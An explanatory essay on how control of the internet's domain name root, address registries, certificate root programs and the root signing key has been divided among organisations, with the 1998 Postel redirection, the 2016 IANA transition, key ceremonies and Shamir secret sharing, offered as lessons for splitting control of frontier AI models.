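# Lessons from internet infrastructure governance for splitting control of advanced AI

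## What are the internet's points of central control, and what would it mean to split control of AI?

The internet is made up of separate networks. There were about 77,900 of them at the start of 2026, according to *BGP in 2025* (2026) from APNIC, the organisation that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region. Telephone companies, universities, governments and cloud firms each run their own, and nobody owns the whole internet. The networks can exchange data without a central operator because they follow the same protocols, which are published sets of rules for how machines communicate.

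A few parts of the internet still need one answer that everyone accepts, such as who holds a given name or numerical address. If two organisations held the same one, a message sent there could reach either. *Protocol registries (IANA)*, from the IETF, the engineering body that writes most of the internet's protocols, says that a network famous for having no central coordination has a technical need for it in certain places. Whoever controls these chokepoints can block or alter what many others do. Since the 1990s, engineers, companies and governments have divided that control in several ways, with mixed results. A handful of companies now control the most advanced AI, and the internet's history offers some evidence about what happens when people try to share that kind of control.

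### One visit to a website

Suppose someone types www.potaroo.net, the site of the network researcher Geoff Huston, into a browser. Computers find one another by number (an IP address), so the domain name system, or DNS, first has to turn the name into a number. The browser passes the name to a resolver, a machine that the user's internet provider typically runs. A resolver with no stored answers has only the addresses of the root servers. It sends the name to one of them and gets back a list of the servers for .net. A .net server returns a list of the servers for potaroo.net, and one of those returns the address. Huston uses this example in APNIC's *The root of the DNS* (2025) and points out that the resolver sends the same query at every stage.

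The protocol for looking up a domain name is open, but the first answer comes from a central list, the root zone, which lists who runs .com, .org, .de and every other top-level domain. It had 1,443 entries in March 2025. Below the root zone, control is divided among many parties. For example, the American company Verisign runs .net, and Huston decides what goes into potaroo.net. The root zone has no entry for Huston's site, so whoever edits it can't delete that site individually, but they could in principle redirect or remove .net and every name under it.

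Resolvers rarely need to consult the root, because they store the answers they get. APNIC's *The DNS root server system gets surprisingly few queries* (2025), based on a talk to government representatives by Jeff Osborn, president of the root server operator ISC, reports that resolvers answer more than 90% of queries from memory and that only about 0.02% require a query to the root. The root server operators' *FAQ* gives a much looser figure of "less than 1%", but Osborn's number looks right. Huston counts more than 130 billion queries a day at the root, which is about 0.026% of the roughly 500 trillion that Osborn counts across the whole system. Around half of the queries that reach the root are for names that don't exist.

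The root is a chokepoint, but power over it takes effect slowly before reaching almost all names. Pat Kane, a Verisign executive, asserts in *Verisign and ICANN Renew Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement* that navigation on the internet would be impossible without daily signing and publication of the root zone. In Huston's more careful account, if every root server stopped responding, nothing would break at first, and then names would stop working one by one as the stored answers expired. For root data, that takes up to two days.

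One set of organisations writes the list and another serves it. Twelve independent operators serve copies from more than 1,900 installations around the world, at their own expense. They have committed to giving everyone complete and unmodified data, and they say in their *FAQ* that requests to block a country or a top-level domain "may be politely declined or ignored". If a court order stopped one operator, the other eleven would keep serving the list.

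ICANN (the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers), a non-profit that the US government created in 1998, is responsible for what the list contains. Its record-keeping tasks go by an older name, IANA (the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority), and are performed by staff at an ICANN affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers, as IANA's *Governance* explains. When the operator of a top-level domain moves its servers, it notifies IANA, which authenticates the request. Verisign, under an agreement with ICANN, then adds a cryptographic signature and publishes the new file. The US government gave up its role in 2016, leaving a system of multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments share decisions and no government has the final say. Analysys Mason's *The internet is governed by no one and everyone* treats ICANN and the IETF as the two main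 examples of this model.

The number the browser now has, an IP address, also comes from central lists. As RIPE NCC's *IANA* describes, IANA allocates large blocks of addresses to five regional registries based on need. The registries pass smaller blocks on to internet providers and other organisations. They are based in Mauritius, Australia, the United States, Uruguay and the Netherlands. Each is a non-profit under its host country's law, and its members elect its board. Anyone, member or not, may propose a change to a registry's policies, according to *Regional Internet Registries* by the NRO, the registries' joint coordinating body.

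No central list determines how data gets to that address. The browser's request travels in small packets, which pass from network to network along routes that the networks learn through the Border Gateway Protocol. Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. A neighbour compares the announcement with the routes it already has, keeps the better one and announces it onward, with itself as the next hop. Tens of thousands of networks do this, and each ends up with a working map of routes, though no two maps are quite the same. In Huston's words, there is "no single authoritative view" of the routing table.

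The drawback is that nobody can make a network consider its effect on others. A network that splits its addresses into many small announcements may save money, but every router elsewhere has to store the extra announcements. On 1 November 2025 the US Department of Agriculture's network withdrew 3,122 such announcements, and the next day it was making only 23. Huston calls the situation a tragedy of the commons that "enlightened self-interest" has so far kept in check.

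A reply from an address doesn't prove who sent it. For an encrypted connection, the site therefore presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to www.potaroo.net. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to confirm such things, signs the certificate. The non-profit Let's Encrypt is the largest by certificates issued. In *10 Years of Let's Encrypt*, Willison quotes co-founder Josh Aas as saying that it is close to protecting a billion websites.

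Verifying the signature is routine protocol work, but deciding whose signatures count requires a list, and there are several. The makers of the big browsers and operating systems each keep their own, with rules for joining and staying on it. The list and its rules together are called a root program. Mozilla's *CA/Root Store Policy Archive* records the rules for the Firefox browser, most recently a version in force since July 2026. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.6* (2025) reserves the company's right to add or remove certificate authorities "at its sole discretion". The policy has since reached version 1.8 (Google, 2026). If a site's authority is missing from the list, visitors may see a warning or an error page instead of the site. Certificate authorities and browser makers also negotiate a common minimum set of rules in a body called the CA/Browser Forum. Google sets stricter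 rules for Chrome, but under its policy no single organisation, Google included, can grant exceptions to the common minimum.

Every step relies on protocols for naming, routing and encryption that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains. The IETF has no members, but more than 7,000 people a year take part as individuals. Its working groups make decisions by "rough consensus" rather than by voting. Adoption of its standards is voluntary, and the IETF denies that it can "control, or even patrol, the Internet".

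That is true of formal powers, but Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) argue in *From TCP/IP to MCP* that whoever defines a widely used protocol has considerable power without any official authority, because everyone gains from using what everyone else uses. Their history of OSI, the internet's main rival protocol suite in the 1980s, supports this. The European Community, IBM and formal international standards bodies endorsed OSI, yet by the early 1990s many of the committees writing it were coordinating their work by email that ran over the internet's protocols. Governments still have no formal role at the IETF. Bucknall and colleagues note that people disagree about whether its process is as open in practice as it is on paper.

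### What there is to control in AI

AI is acquiring protocols too. The Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024 and handed to an industry foundation a year later, gives AI systems a standard way to use outside tools. Bucknall and colleagues, whose comparison deals mainly with this protocol, find that a few people and companies make the decisions about such protocols. This concentration matters for who shapes the market in AI tools, but less for who controls the models, because a model can run without the protocol as long as it has weights and chips.

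Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a full copy can run and alter the model. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. In late 2026, the companies that train the leading frontier models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, keep the weights to themselves and let customers use the models over the internet. The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the leading frontier models.

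Compute means the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a few large cloud and AI companies operate most of the data centres that use them.

Safety standards are rules on what a developer must test for, which results should stop a release, and how closely to guard the model's weights. Each leading company still mostly writes and applies its own standards, while governments, especially the European Union, add legal duties.

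Only the last of these looks much like any step in visiting a website. The root zone is a public file that anyone can copy without gaining any power, whereas anyone who copies a model's weights has the model itself. People disagree about how much this and other differences weaken the comparison, but we can still ask the same questions about both systems.

### Four ways to split control

"Splitting control" covers at least four different ideas. An arrangement can do well on one and badly on another, so it helps to consider them separately.

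One test of whether control is split is whether anyone can act alone. A joint bank account protects its owners from each other only if every withdrawal needs both signatures. Google can remove a certificate authority from Chrome's list of trusted authorities without anyone else's agreement, whereas a change to the root zone normally passes through the domain's operator, IANA and Verisign in turn. For AI weights, the test is whether one company, or one employee with the right access, can copy, alter or release a model.

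The power to block a decision is separate from the power to make one alone. All five regions must accept the same text of any global rule for allocating addresses to the regional registries, so no region can adopt a rule alone, but any region can block one. Vetoes can block good decisions as easily as bad ones, so for AI much depends on what the veto covers. A veto over releasing a new model favors caution, while a veto over shutting down a dangerous one can keep it running.

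The right to inspect a system lets people detect misuse even if they have no power to make decisions themselves. Anyone can download the root zone, as IANA's *Root Zone Management* sets out, and compare today's list with yesterday's. Users of a hosted AI model, which stays on its provider's machines, see little besides its answers unless the company publishes more or lets an outside evaluator in. Inspection can't stop misuse by itself, so it is worth having when the people who inspect, or the people they tell, can also block a decision or leave.

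A telephone company treats a customer better when it knows she can leave and take her number to another company. A website owner who has a dispute with one certificate authority can likewise get a certificate from another. A user who dislikes Chrome's list of trusted authorities can switch to Firefox, or add an authority in the computer's own settings. The root zone is much harder to leave. Anyone can set up a rival root, but a name that exists only there works only for people whose resolvers use that root, so for most purposes it doesn't work.

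In AI, the ability to leave protects customers but weakens safety standards. A business is safer from a provider that abuses its position if it can move its work to another company's model, or to an open-weight model on its own machines. But a safety standard doesn't really bind a developer that can abandon it whenever following it becomes expensive.

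## How did control of the domain name root pass from one government to a shared body?

Until the late 1990s, control of the root rested largely on trust in Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California who had kept the internet's central lists since he was a graduate student. In a 1972 memo, he proposed appointing "a czar (me?)" to hand out the numbers that protocols use. He kept that job, and took on much more, until he died in 1998. SSAC's *Overview and History of the IANA Functions* (2014), a report by ICANN's security advisers, describes his work as largely ad hoc, an unwritten part of research projects that the US Department of Defense funded.

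Postel oversaw what the root zone contained, but from 1993 a private company, Network Solutions, ran the server from which the other root servers copied it. The company also registered every name in .com, .net and .org, and in 1995 the US government let it charge $50 a year for each. In 1996 Postel proposed adding as many as 150 top-level domains, which would have competed with those three, and a later plan that he helped organize settled on seven. If Network Solutions refused to publish the new domains, almost no one would be able to use them.

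*Jon Postel's papers* (Carpenter, 2025) reproduces John Gilmore's recollection that Postel feared exactly this. Gilmore, who sat with Postel on the board of the Internet Society, was hardly neutral. He belonged to the group that hoped to run the seven new domains and had already signed up almost a hundred companies to sell names in them.

### The January 1998 redirection

On 28 January 1998 Postel emailed the operators of the other root servers and asked them to copy the list from his machine instead of the one at Network Solutions. He had not told Network Solutions or the government. His copy was identical, so users noticed nothing. The Internet Hall of Fame reports that eight operators complied, while Tech Monitor reports five.

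Two days later the government published its own plan for reorganizing the domain name system. Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on internet policy, spoke to Postel by phone. On 3 February Postel told the operators to switch back and announced that a "test" was complete.

People still argue about whether Postel's change to the root servers was a test. Simon (2002), in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*, published the emails and pointed out that the original instruction doesn't mention a test. Postel called the change "a small step" towards the day when IANA would edit and publish the root itself. Simon also has a taped interview in which Magaziner says that Postel suggested the word "test" during their call, to save face. The engineer Dave Crocker maintained that Postel was testing whether the internet could get around Network Solutions if the company went rogue,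 and that he had explained this weeks earlier. The emails fit Simon's account better, though a trial run and a show of strength would have looked much the same from outside.

Postel could move the root because the operators trusted him, though no contract gave him that power. The White House could reverse the move with a phone call, probably because the government funded his work. Neither side had a clear legal claim, and a disagreement between them could have left the internet with two competing roots.

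### ICANN under supervision

In June 1998, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, set out the government's plan for a more formal arrangement in *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), usually called the White Paper. The agency argued that businesses needed a sturdier structure, that users outside the United States wanted a say, and that people with no formal accountability shouldn't be deciding on new domains. It invited the private sector to form a non-profit corporation to take over. Governments could advise the corporation, but the plan restricted their officials from sitting on its board. The United States would withdraw by 30 September 2000.

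Some commenters on the draft objected that a corporation based in the United States would impose American law on everyone. NTIA replied that the expertise was in the United States, that other countries' laws would still apply, and that people would raise similar objections to any other location.

The new corporation was ICANN. Postel assembled its first board "somewhat secretly, somewhat arbitrarily", according to Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who took part in these arguments and later wrote a history of them (interview in Hendrix, 2025, *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*). Postel was due to become ICANN's chief technology officer, but he died that October after heart surgery.

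Meanwhile, the government closed the gap Postel had exposed. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Amendment 11 to Cooperative Agreement Between NSI and U.S. Government* (1998), Network Solutions had to ask a US official for written direction before making or rejecting any change to the root zone. The company could therefore no longer block a new domain to protect its business, as Postel had feared, but nobody else could get one published without the US government's agreement. Verisign bought Network Solutions in 2000 and took over publishing the root zone.

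The United States stayed for sixteen years after the withdrawal date, in large part because of ICANN's own behavior. According to Mueller, the Commerce Department approved ICANN on the understanding that it would create a membership that would help elect the board. ICANN stalled, cut the number of elected seats and then held an election, which several of its critics won. The rest of the board shut them out, and ICANN later abolished the elections. One of the winners, Karl Auerbach, says in a comment under CircleID's *The Public Interest and the Root* that while he was a director, he had to sue ICANN for 18 months to see its financial ledgers.

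In 2002 ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, called the experiment a failure and asked governments to rescue it, Mueller said in a conference speech published by the Internet Governance Project (2024). ICANN remained under supervision because few people trusted it to act well on its own.

### How a change reached the root before 2016

Suppose that the operator of a country's domain wanted to replace one of its servers. As SSAC lays it out, the request went through six steps:

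1. The operator submitted the change to ICANN.
2. ICANN checked it and forwarded it to NTIA, with a copy to Verisign.
3. NTIA confirmed that ICANN had followed its procedures, and authorized Verisign to go ahead.
4. Verisign edited the root zone, signed it and placed it on its distribution servers, which it did twice a day.
5. The thirteen root servers fetched the new version. (Verisign runs two of them, which is why there are only twelve operators.)
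6. Verisign told ICANN and NTIA that the change was complete, and ICANN told the operator.

In slides about the third step, NTIA (2014) called its own role "clerical and administrative". Its staff checked that the message had come through a secure channel, that it contained the standard information, and that ICANN had certified that it had followed the rules, but they didn't judge the content. In November 2014 they handled 47 changes to the root zone file, 30 changes to contact records and 22 requests to create a domain or transfer one to a new operator, and answered every request within a day. Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability* finds no record that NTIA ever refused a change that ICANN had decided on.

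NTIA had more power than its routine role suggests. ICANN and Verisign each had an agreement with NTIA for this work but no contract with each other. According to a reader comment on CircleID, this meant NTIA could have skipped the first two steps and told Verisign what to put in the file, and Congress or the president could have ordered it to do so. The pre-2016 arrangement therefore involved several parties but still let one of them act alone, at least on paper. Other governments, many of which regard their country's domain as a national resource, had to rely on American restraint.

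### Why Washington let go

Those governments had complained since a series of United Nations meetings that began in 2002. Their complaint was hard to answer because the United States kept arguing that governments shouldn't run the internet, while holding a power over the root that no other government had. Other countries pressed the United States hard on this contradiction in late 2012, at a treaty conference of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Mueller thinks this pressure persuaded the Obama administration to do what the White Paper had promised.

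In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, began to disclose how much of the world's communications the agency was collecting. Mueller notes that the surveillance had nothing to do with the root zone, but he thinks people were not entirely unfair to link the two. Both made it harder to see the United States as a neutral caretaker.

That October, the heads of ten organizations that coordinate the internet's technical side met in Uruguay. In W3C's *Montevideo Statement on the Future of Internet Cooperation* (2013), they called for "accelerating the globalization of ICANN and IANA functions", with all governments on an equal footing. ICANN's chief executive and the heads of all five regional address registries signed it, so the people who ran the system were now publicly asking the US government to give up its supervisory role.

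On 14 March 2014, NTIA (2014) announced that it would give up its oversight of the domain name root. It asked ICANN to gather proposals for a replacement that would support multistakeholder governance, keep the domain name system stable and secure, satisfy the people who used IANA's services, and keep the internet open. NTIA said it would also reject any plan that replaced it with a government or an intergovernmental body. This ruled out a handover to the United Nations, the outcome American critics feared most.

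The people drafting the plan also demanded that ICANN reform itself first, and the US government agreed. Only then did outsiders have real leverage over ICANN, because it wanted independence and couldn't get it without them, and they used that leverage to rewrite its bylaws.

Congress fought over the transfer until the last days. Senator Ted Cruz and his allies argued that the administration was handing the internet to Russia and China and that censorship would follow. Lawyers at the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, considered whether the administration was giving away federal property. Their opinion, in the Benton Institute's *Property Implications of Proposed Transition of U.S. Government Oversight*, was that the root zone file probably wasn't government property. Four states sued anyway, and a federal judge in Texas refused to stop the transfer. The contract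 expired on 1 October 2016.

### What replaced the Commerce Department

A change to the root zone now takes a shorter path, and no outside body approves individual changes. IANA's *Root Zone Change Request Process* (2013), last revised just before the handover, describes the steps. Staff check that the request is complete and run technical tests. After the domain's listed contacts confirm that they agree, staff review the request against any special obligations and repeat the tests in case something has changed. Verisign, now under contract with ICANN, then publishes the result.

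So the handover removed a check on each edit without replacing it. The four new checks apply to the organization, and most of them work after the fact.

Public Technical Identifiers, the affiliate that performs the IANA work, has its own board and bylaws. This keeps the staff who process requests apart from the people who argue about policy. The separation is modest, since ICANN is the affiliate's only member and funds it. ICANN's bylaws add a stronger protection by providing for regular reviews of the affiliate's performance, which can lead to the naming work moving to a different operator.

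The Empowered Community is a legal body made up of five groups that already existed inside ICANN. They represent the regional address registries, the operators of country domains, the parties interested in generic domains such as .com, individual internet users, and governments. Together they can reject ICANN's budgets, strategic plans and ordinary bylaw changes, and can remove individual directors or the whole board. Changes to the most important bylaws need their approval.

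The thresholds are a k-of-n quorum rule, meaning an action needs the support of at least k of n named holders. Rejecting a budget or dismissing the entire board takes four of the five groups. Blocking an ordinary bylaw change takes three, provided no more than one objects. Governments together are one of the five groups, so they have no veto, and they lose their vote when the dispute is about a board decision that followed their own formal advice.

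Commentators disagree about whether a court would enforce all this. John Curran, who heads the North American address registry, calls the arrangement a real layer of legal oversight, though he says he speaks as a layperson. Auerbach, a California lawyer, doubts it. He objects that a "membership" with only one member is legally suspect, and that California law gives outsiders little power to overturn a board's decisions. His first objection seems mistaken, because the bylaws make the Empowered Community a "designator", with the right to appoint and remove directors, and not a member. His second is stronger. If a board ignored the rejection of its budget, the community's surest remedy would be to dismiss the board, which is a drastic response to a budget dispute.

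Anyone whom ICANN has harmed by breaking its own bylaws can seek independent review by a panel of outside arbitrators. Sophia Bekele, whose organization applied to run .africa, examines the results in *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* (2026) and finds that winners often gain very little. In her own case, a panel ruled that ICANN's board had violated its bylaws, but her organization didn't get the domain. A judge then blocked its lawsuit because its lawyers had told the panel that they had no other forum. The applicant for .inc, .llc and .llp also won, and ICANN had to pay $235,000 in fees, but the applicant didn't get the domains. A case over .persiangulf ran up more than $274,000 in panel fees before it ended in January 2026, although the claimant company had ceased to exist in 2018, apparently without anyone noticing.

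Bekele writes as a losing applicant, and her claims of staff misconduct never went to trial. The first two rulings also came before October 2016, when the new bylaws made panel decisions binding. A better test of the reformed process is the complaint that Namecheap, a domain name seller, filed in 2020 over ICANN's removal of price limits on .org and other domains. Namecheap won on transparency, but the contracts it had challenged did not change. This supports Bekele's main point that a panel can find that the board broke a rule but mostly leaves the board to decide how to respond.

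**The root server operators.** ICANN is one of the twelve organizations that serve the list. Its contract with the US government didn't bind the other eleven, and they don't take orders from ICANN about what to load. Postel's redirection showed that they can change where they get the list. They have less freedom today than in 1998 because many resolvers now reject a list without Verisign's signature. An operator could refuse a bad update and keep serving the previous version for a while, but it couldn't write its own version.

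### Ukraine's request

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains, including .ru. Revoking them would gradually have made every site and email address under them unreachable, both in Russia and abroad. Fedorov argued that this would limit Russian propaganda. Göran Marby, then ICANN's chief executive, refused within days, saying that ICANN's job was to keep the internet working and that it didn't take punitive action.

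None of the new checks were needed, because ICANN had no procedure for deleting a country's domain as a punishment. Requests normally come from a domain's own operator. When someone wants to transfer a domain, IANA asks both the old and new operators to agree, and before the handover it would wait, sometimes for years, if they didn't. These habits make ICANN slow, and here they made it easy to refuse. An organization with a broader mandate, such as responsibility for online harm, would have found it much harder to justify doing nothing.

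Mueller treats the refusal as good evidence that ICANN is neutral. In Georgia Tech's *How a Decades-Old Tech Battle Remains as Relevant Today as Ever*, a summary of his book, he gives the story "a moderately happy ending" and considers independence, which he campaigned for, "clearly preferable to the alternatives". But he also finds ICANN's policymaking cumbersome, faults its slow response to European privacy law, and says elsewhere that it was "a mess for its first 12 years".

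His verdict seems right when ICANN is compared with control by governments, as he intends. Bekele asks instead whether a person whom ICANN has wronged can get a remedy, and ICANN's record on that is poor. The Ukrainian case is also weaker evidence than it first appears, because Ukraine had no legal power over ICANN. An order from an American court would be a much harder test.

### The .org sale and the reach of US law

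Whoever controls a non-profit called the Public Interest Registry controls, in practice, the .org domain, which many charities use. In November 2019 the registry's parent, the Internet Society, agreed to sell it to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. ICANN had lifted the limits on .org prices a few months before, and non-profits around the world protested that a profit-seeking owner would raise fees on customers who couldn't easily leave. A charity that changes its domain name has to change every link and email address that anyone has for it.

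Under its contract with the registry, ICANN could withhold consent to a change of control, but for months it was unclear whether it would. In April 2020, California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, wrote to ICANN urging it to reject the deal. He had the authority to do more than urge, because his office supervises non-profits chartered by the state, including ICANN. Two weeks later the board refused consent, citing, among other reasons, the $360 million of debt that the registry would have taken on.

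It's hard to know how the board would have voted without the letter, because ICANN had also received plenty of objections from other people. But the Empowered Community has no power to veto a decision about a registry's contract, and the outsider with the most legal authority over ICANN was an elected official of one American state. The outcome was therefore partly due to US law.

Joanna Kulesza, a law professor in Poland who wrote the CircleID essay that Auerbach and Curran commented on, objects to this dependence. She complains that the root serves the whole world but is governed by private contracts and California non-profit law. No treaty gives a country or a community any right to take part. She wants public-law duties such as fair procedure and a tribunal that can order binding remedies, which she says needn't mean government control.

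American courts have already had a chance to interfere. In 2014 victims of terrorism who had won judgments against Iran, Syria and North Korea tried to collect by seizing those countries' domains through ICANN. ICANN argued that a country's domain isn't property. In August 2016 a US appeals court ruled for ICANN, mainly because a seizure would have harmed other people who relied on the domains. The ruling is reassuring about how one court used its power, but the court didn't say it lacked the power to order a seizure.

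Moving ICANN abroad would exchange one country's law for another's, as NTIA pointed out in 1998. The European Union has since written cybersecurity rules that, according to Mueller, attempt to regulate root servers, and ICANN has had to ask for an exemption from an American law on reporting cyber incidents. Spreading the organizations that run the root across several countries would help more, but that has only partly happened. ICANN, its affiliate and Verisign are all American, as are nine of the twelve root server operators, including three that are parts of the US government. The other three operators are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If a US court ordered ICANN and Verisign to delete a country's domain, the three foreign operators could keep serving the old list for about two weeks, until its signatures expired.

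## How is the root's signing key kept out of any one person's hands?

Many resolvers check the root zone's signatures because the domain name system originally gave them no way to tell a real answer from a forged one. If an attacker's false address for a bank reached a resolver before the real one did, the attacker could send the bank's customers to a copy of its site. The resolver would also store the false address and give it to everyone who asked. DNSSEC, a set of security extensions, adds signatures to the data. According to ICANN (2026), these let a resolver verify that an answer is legitimate and that nobody changed it on the way.

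A private key stays secret and makes digital signatures, which anyone with the matching public key can check. If Huston signs potaroo.net, the .net zone publishes a signed fingerprint of his public key, and the root zone publishes a signed fingerprint of the key for .net. No zone sits above the root to sign a fingerprint of its key, so resolvers need a copy of the root's public key, called a trust anchor, in advance. SANOG's *Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026), a set of ICANN slides for network operators in South Asia, warns that a resolver without the right trust anchor may return errors instead of addresses.

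Only some people benefit from the protection or are affected by the errors. In APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026), Huston estimates that about 35% of internet users rely entirely on resolvers that check signatures.

The root has two kinds of private key because one key couldn't be both easy to reach and safe. Verisign publishes a new root zone every day, so it needs a signing key at hand. But the trust anchor is stored on a vast number of machines and takes years to replace, so the private key that matches it should stay offline. That key, called the key signing key, can stay offline because it signs only the short list of public keys that resolvers should accept for the root. The zone signing keys on the list then sign the data itself. Similarly, a company director might sign a card at the bank naming the people who may sign checks. Verisign holds the zone signing keys, and ICANN holds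 the key signing key.

### Inside a ceremony

ICANN uses the key signing key only at formal ceremonies. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists 62 up to August 2026, usually four a year. At a typical ceremony, ICANN signs the working keys for a three-month period. *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026) places the August ceremony in El Segundo, California, one of two sites. The other is in Culpeper, Virginia. Both hold copies of the key, so a fire at one site wouldn't destroy every copy.

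ICANN keeps the key inside hardware security modules, devices that make signatures without revealing the key and erase it if someone tries to open them. It never connects the modules to a network. Between ceremonies, it keeps them in one safe and the credentials that activate them in another.

ICANN's staff divide the work of running the ceremony. One person leads it, another keeps a record as witness, and each safe has its own controller. The people who activate the key come from outside ICANN. Each site has seven crypto officers, volunteers from the internet's technical community around the world, and each officer keeps the physical key to a box inside the credentials safe. A module needs the credentials of at least three of the seven to sign.

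On the day, the officers open their boxes and compare the serial numbers on the tamper-evident bags inside with the record of the previous ceremony. The leader starts a laptop that has no hard disk and connects it to a module, and three officers hand over their credentials to activate the module. Verisign has sent a file with its public working keys for the coming quarter. Its representative reads out a fingerprint of the file, and everyone checks that it matches the one on the screen. The module signs the keys, and the staff seal the equipment in new numbered bags and return it to the safes. ICANN streams the whole procedure and publishes the script and logs, and an outside firm audits the controls each year.

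Three officers can't use the key without ICANN's staff, because ICANN controls the building and the safes. To use it without the officers, the staff would have to break into three boxes, and the cameras and sealed bags would make that hard to hide.

Seven other volunteers, called recovery key share holders, would be needed only if the modules at both sites failed. At least five of them would then have to help ICANN restore the key from an encrypted backup. Each holds a share of the secret that unlocks the backup, and the shares are useless without the backup itself. PortSwigger's *Important insights gleaned from first-ever root key roll, says ICANN* less exactly describes the backup as distributed among seven keyholders.

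### Splitting a secret by hand

Simply cutting a secret into pieces works badly. If seven people each hold one digit of a seven-digit code, any six of them can find the last digit in at most ten tries, and if one piece is lost, the others may have to guess it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that avoids both problems.

Suppose that the secret is 5, and any three holders should be able to recover it. The person who divides it picks two other numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and writes a formula:

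f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x²

All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The shares are the values of the formula at different points:

- Holder 1 gets f(1) = 5 + 3 + 2 = 10.
- Holder 2 gets f(2) = 5 + 6 + 8 = 19, which leaves 2.
- Holder 3 gets f(3) = 5 + 9 + 18 = 32, which leaves 15.

Further holders get f(4), f(5) and so on, and the person who made the formula destroys it.

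The secret is the formula's value at zero. Three points determine a formula of this kind, so any three holders can recover the secret. Holders 1, 2 and 3 calculate 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3), which is 30 − 6 + 15 = 39, and 39 leaves a remainder of 5. The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 work whatever numbers the formula contains. If the formula is a + bx + cx², the same calculation gives 3(a + b + c) − 3(a + 2b + 4c) + (a + 3b + 9c), where the b's and c's cancel and only a remains. A different set of three holders would need different multipliers.

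Two holders together learn nothing about the secret. Holders 1 and 2 can compute 30 − 6 = 24, but they still need to add the third share, which could be anything from 0 to 16. Each possible share gives a different secret, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody could try every possibility. Requiring five holders takes a longer formula, with terms up to x⁴.

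The basic method has two weaknesses. First, if holder 3 gives 16 instead of 15, the sum comes to 6, and nothing in the arithmetic shows that anyone cheated. Second, the recovered secret exists in one place, at least briefly, and whoever controls the machine that combines the shares can take it. Designers therefore try to combine shares inside tamper-resistant hardware. Both problems would also apply to a key that unlocks a model's weights or authorizes a chip's firmware.

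### How much protection seven people give

A quorum should be hard to corrupt but easy to assemble, and those aims conflict. Suppose each of seven holders independently has a 5% chance of being corruptible. The chance that none is corruptible is 0.95⁷, or 69.8%. The chance is 25.7% for exactly one, 4.1% for exactly two, and about 0.4% for three or more.

Suppose instead that all are honest, but each has a 20% chance of being unable to attend. The table compares several rules using these invented figures.

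| Rule | Chance that enough holders are corrupt to misuse the key | Chance that too few can attend to use it |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 5% | 20% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 15% |
| 7 of 7 | less than one in a billion | 79% |

Requiring three of seven is sensible for something ICANN does every quarter. Five of seven suits a recovery that should almost never happen, since ICANN could wait for a missing holder. The root is slightly less safe than it looks in the table because each site has its own seven officers, and an attacker needs only one of the two groups. The chance that at least one group contains three corruptible officers is about 0.75%.

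The assumption of independence is much more doubtful. ICANN selects all the officers, and they belong to a small profession whose members often know each other. They rely on the same equipment and ICANN staff. A flaw in the modules, for instance, could compromise the key even if every officer were honest. A 1% chance of an event that compromises a whole group at once would raise that group's risk from 0.4% to about 1.4%, and adding more officers of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

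If officers' absences are independent, as the table assumes, a ceremony would fail for lack of officers about once in two hundred attempts. That assumption failed badly during the pandemic, when travel bans stopped nearly everyone at once. According to an ICANN timeline on nog.fi, the site of Finland's network operators, the volunteers couldn't travel in 2020 or 2021.

ICANN relaxed the arrangement for the April 2020 ceremony. Several officers sent the keys to their boxes to ICANN's staff, who stood in for them while they watched by video. The staff then had physical control of both halves of a system meant to keep them from acting alone. According to IANA's list, ICANN also signed nine months of working keys at that ceremony, and another nine months at the next one in February 2021. Relaxing the arrangement was probably the right decision, since letting the signatures lapse would have broken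 name lookups for everyone behind a checking resolver. But this means the quorum rule was partly a policy that ICANN could suspend in an emergency, and ICANN itself judged when there was one.

Ordinary equipment can delay a ceremony too. In February 2020, before the travel bans, a ceremony in California ran four days late because a safe wouldn't open and a locksmith had to drill it.

### The first change of key

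A key becomes riskier with age because attackers have had longer to work on it. Huston adds in his APNIC article that operators need practice at replacing keys. The target life of the root's key signing key is five years, but the first key was in use for eight and the second for almost as long.

Replacing the key is slow because the root has no parent zone through which to announce a new one. Instead, ICANN publishes the new key in the root zone under the old key's signature. If a resolver's software supports automatic updating, it starts to trust the new key after detecting it there for 30 days. Otherwise, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, operators should follow their vendor's instructions, and many vendors send the new key with their regular software updates.

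ICANN planned the first change of the key for 11 October 2017. Some resolvers had recently begun to report which keys they trusted, and a number of them listed only the old one. ICANN (2018) called the signals "confusing" and postponed the change by a year to investigate. Verisign supported the delay in a post on CircleID (2017), because there was no urgent security reason to replace the key and the reports gave only a lower bound on how many resolvers might fail.

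ICANN finally switched keys on 11 October 2018, with little disruption. Measurements in *Analyzing the KSK Roll* (Huston, 2018) show that the old signature disappeared from resolvers' caches over the next 48 hours. ICANN found no significant number of users with lasting problems, and nothing close to the level at which it would have reversed the change (*First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed*, 2018). A later review by Verisign and ICANN staff attributed the few disruptions to poor preparation and found no sign that the mechanism had malfunctioned.

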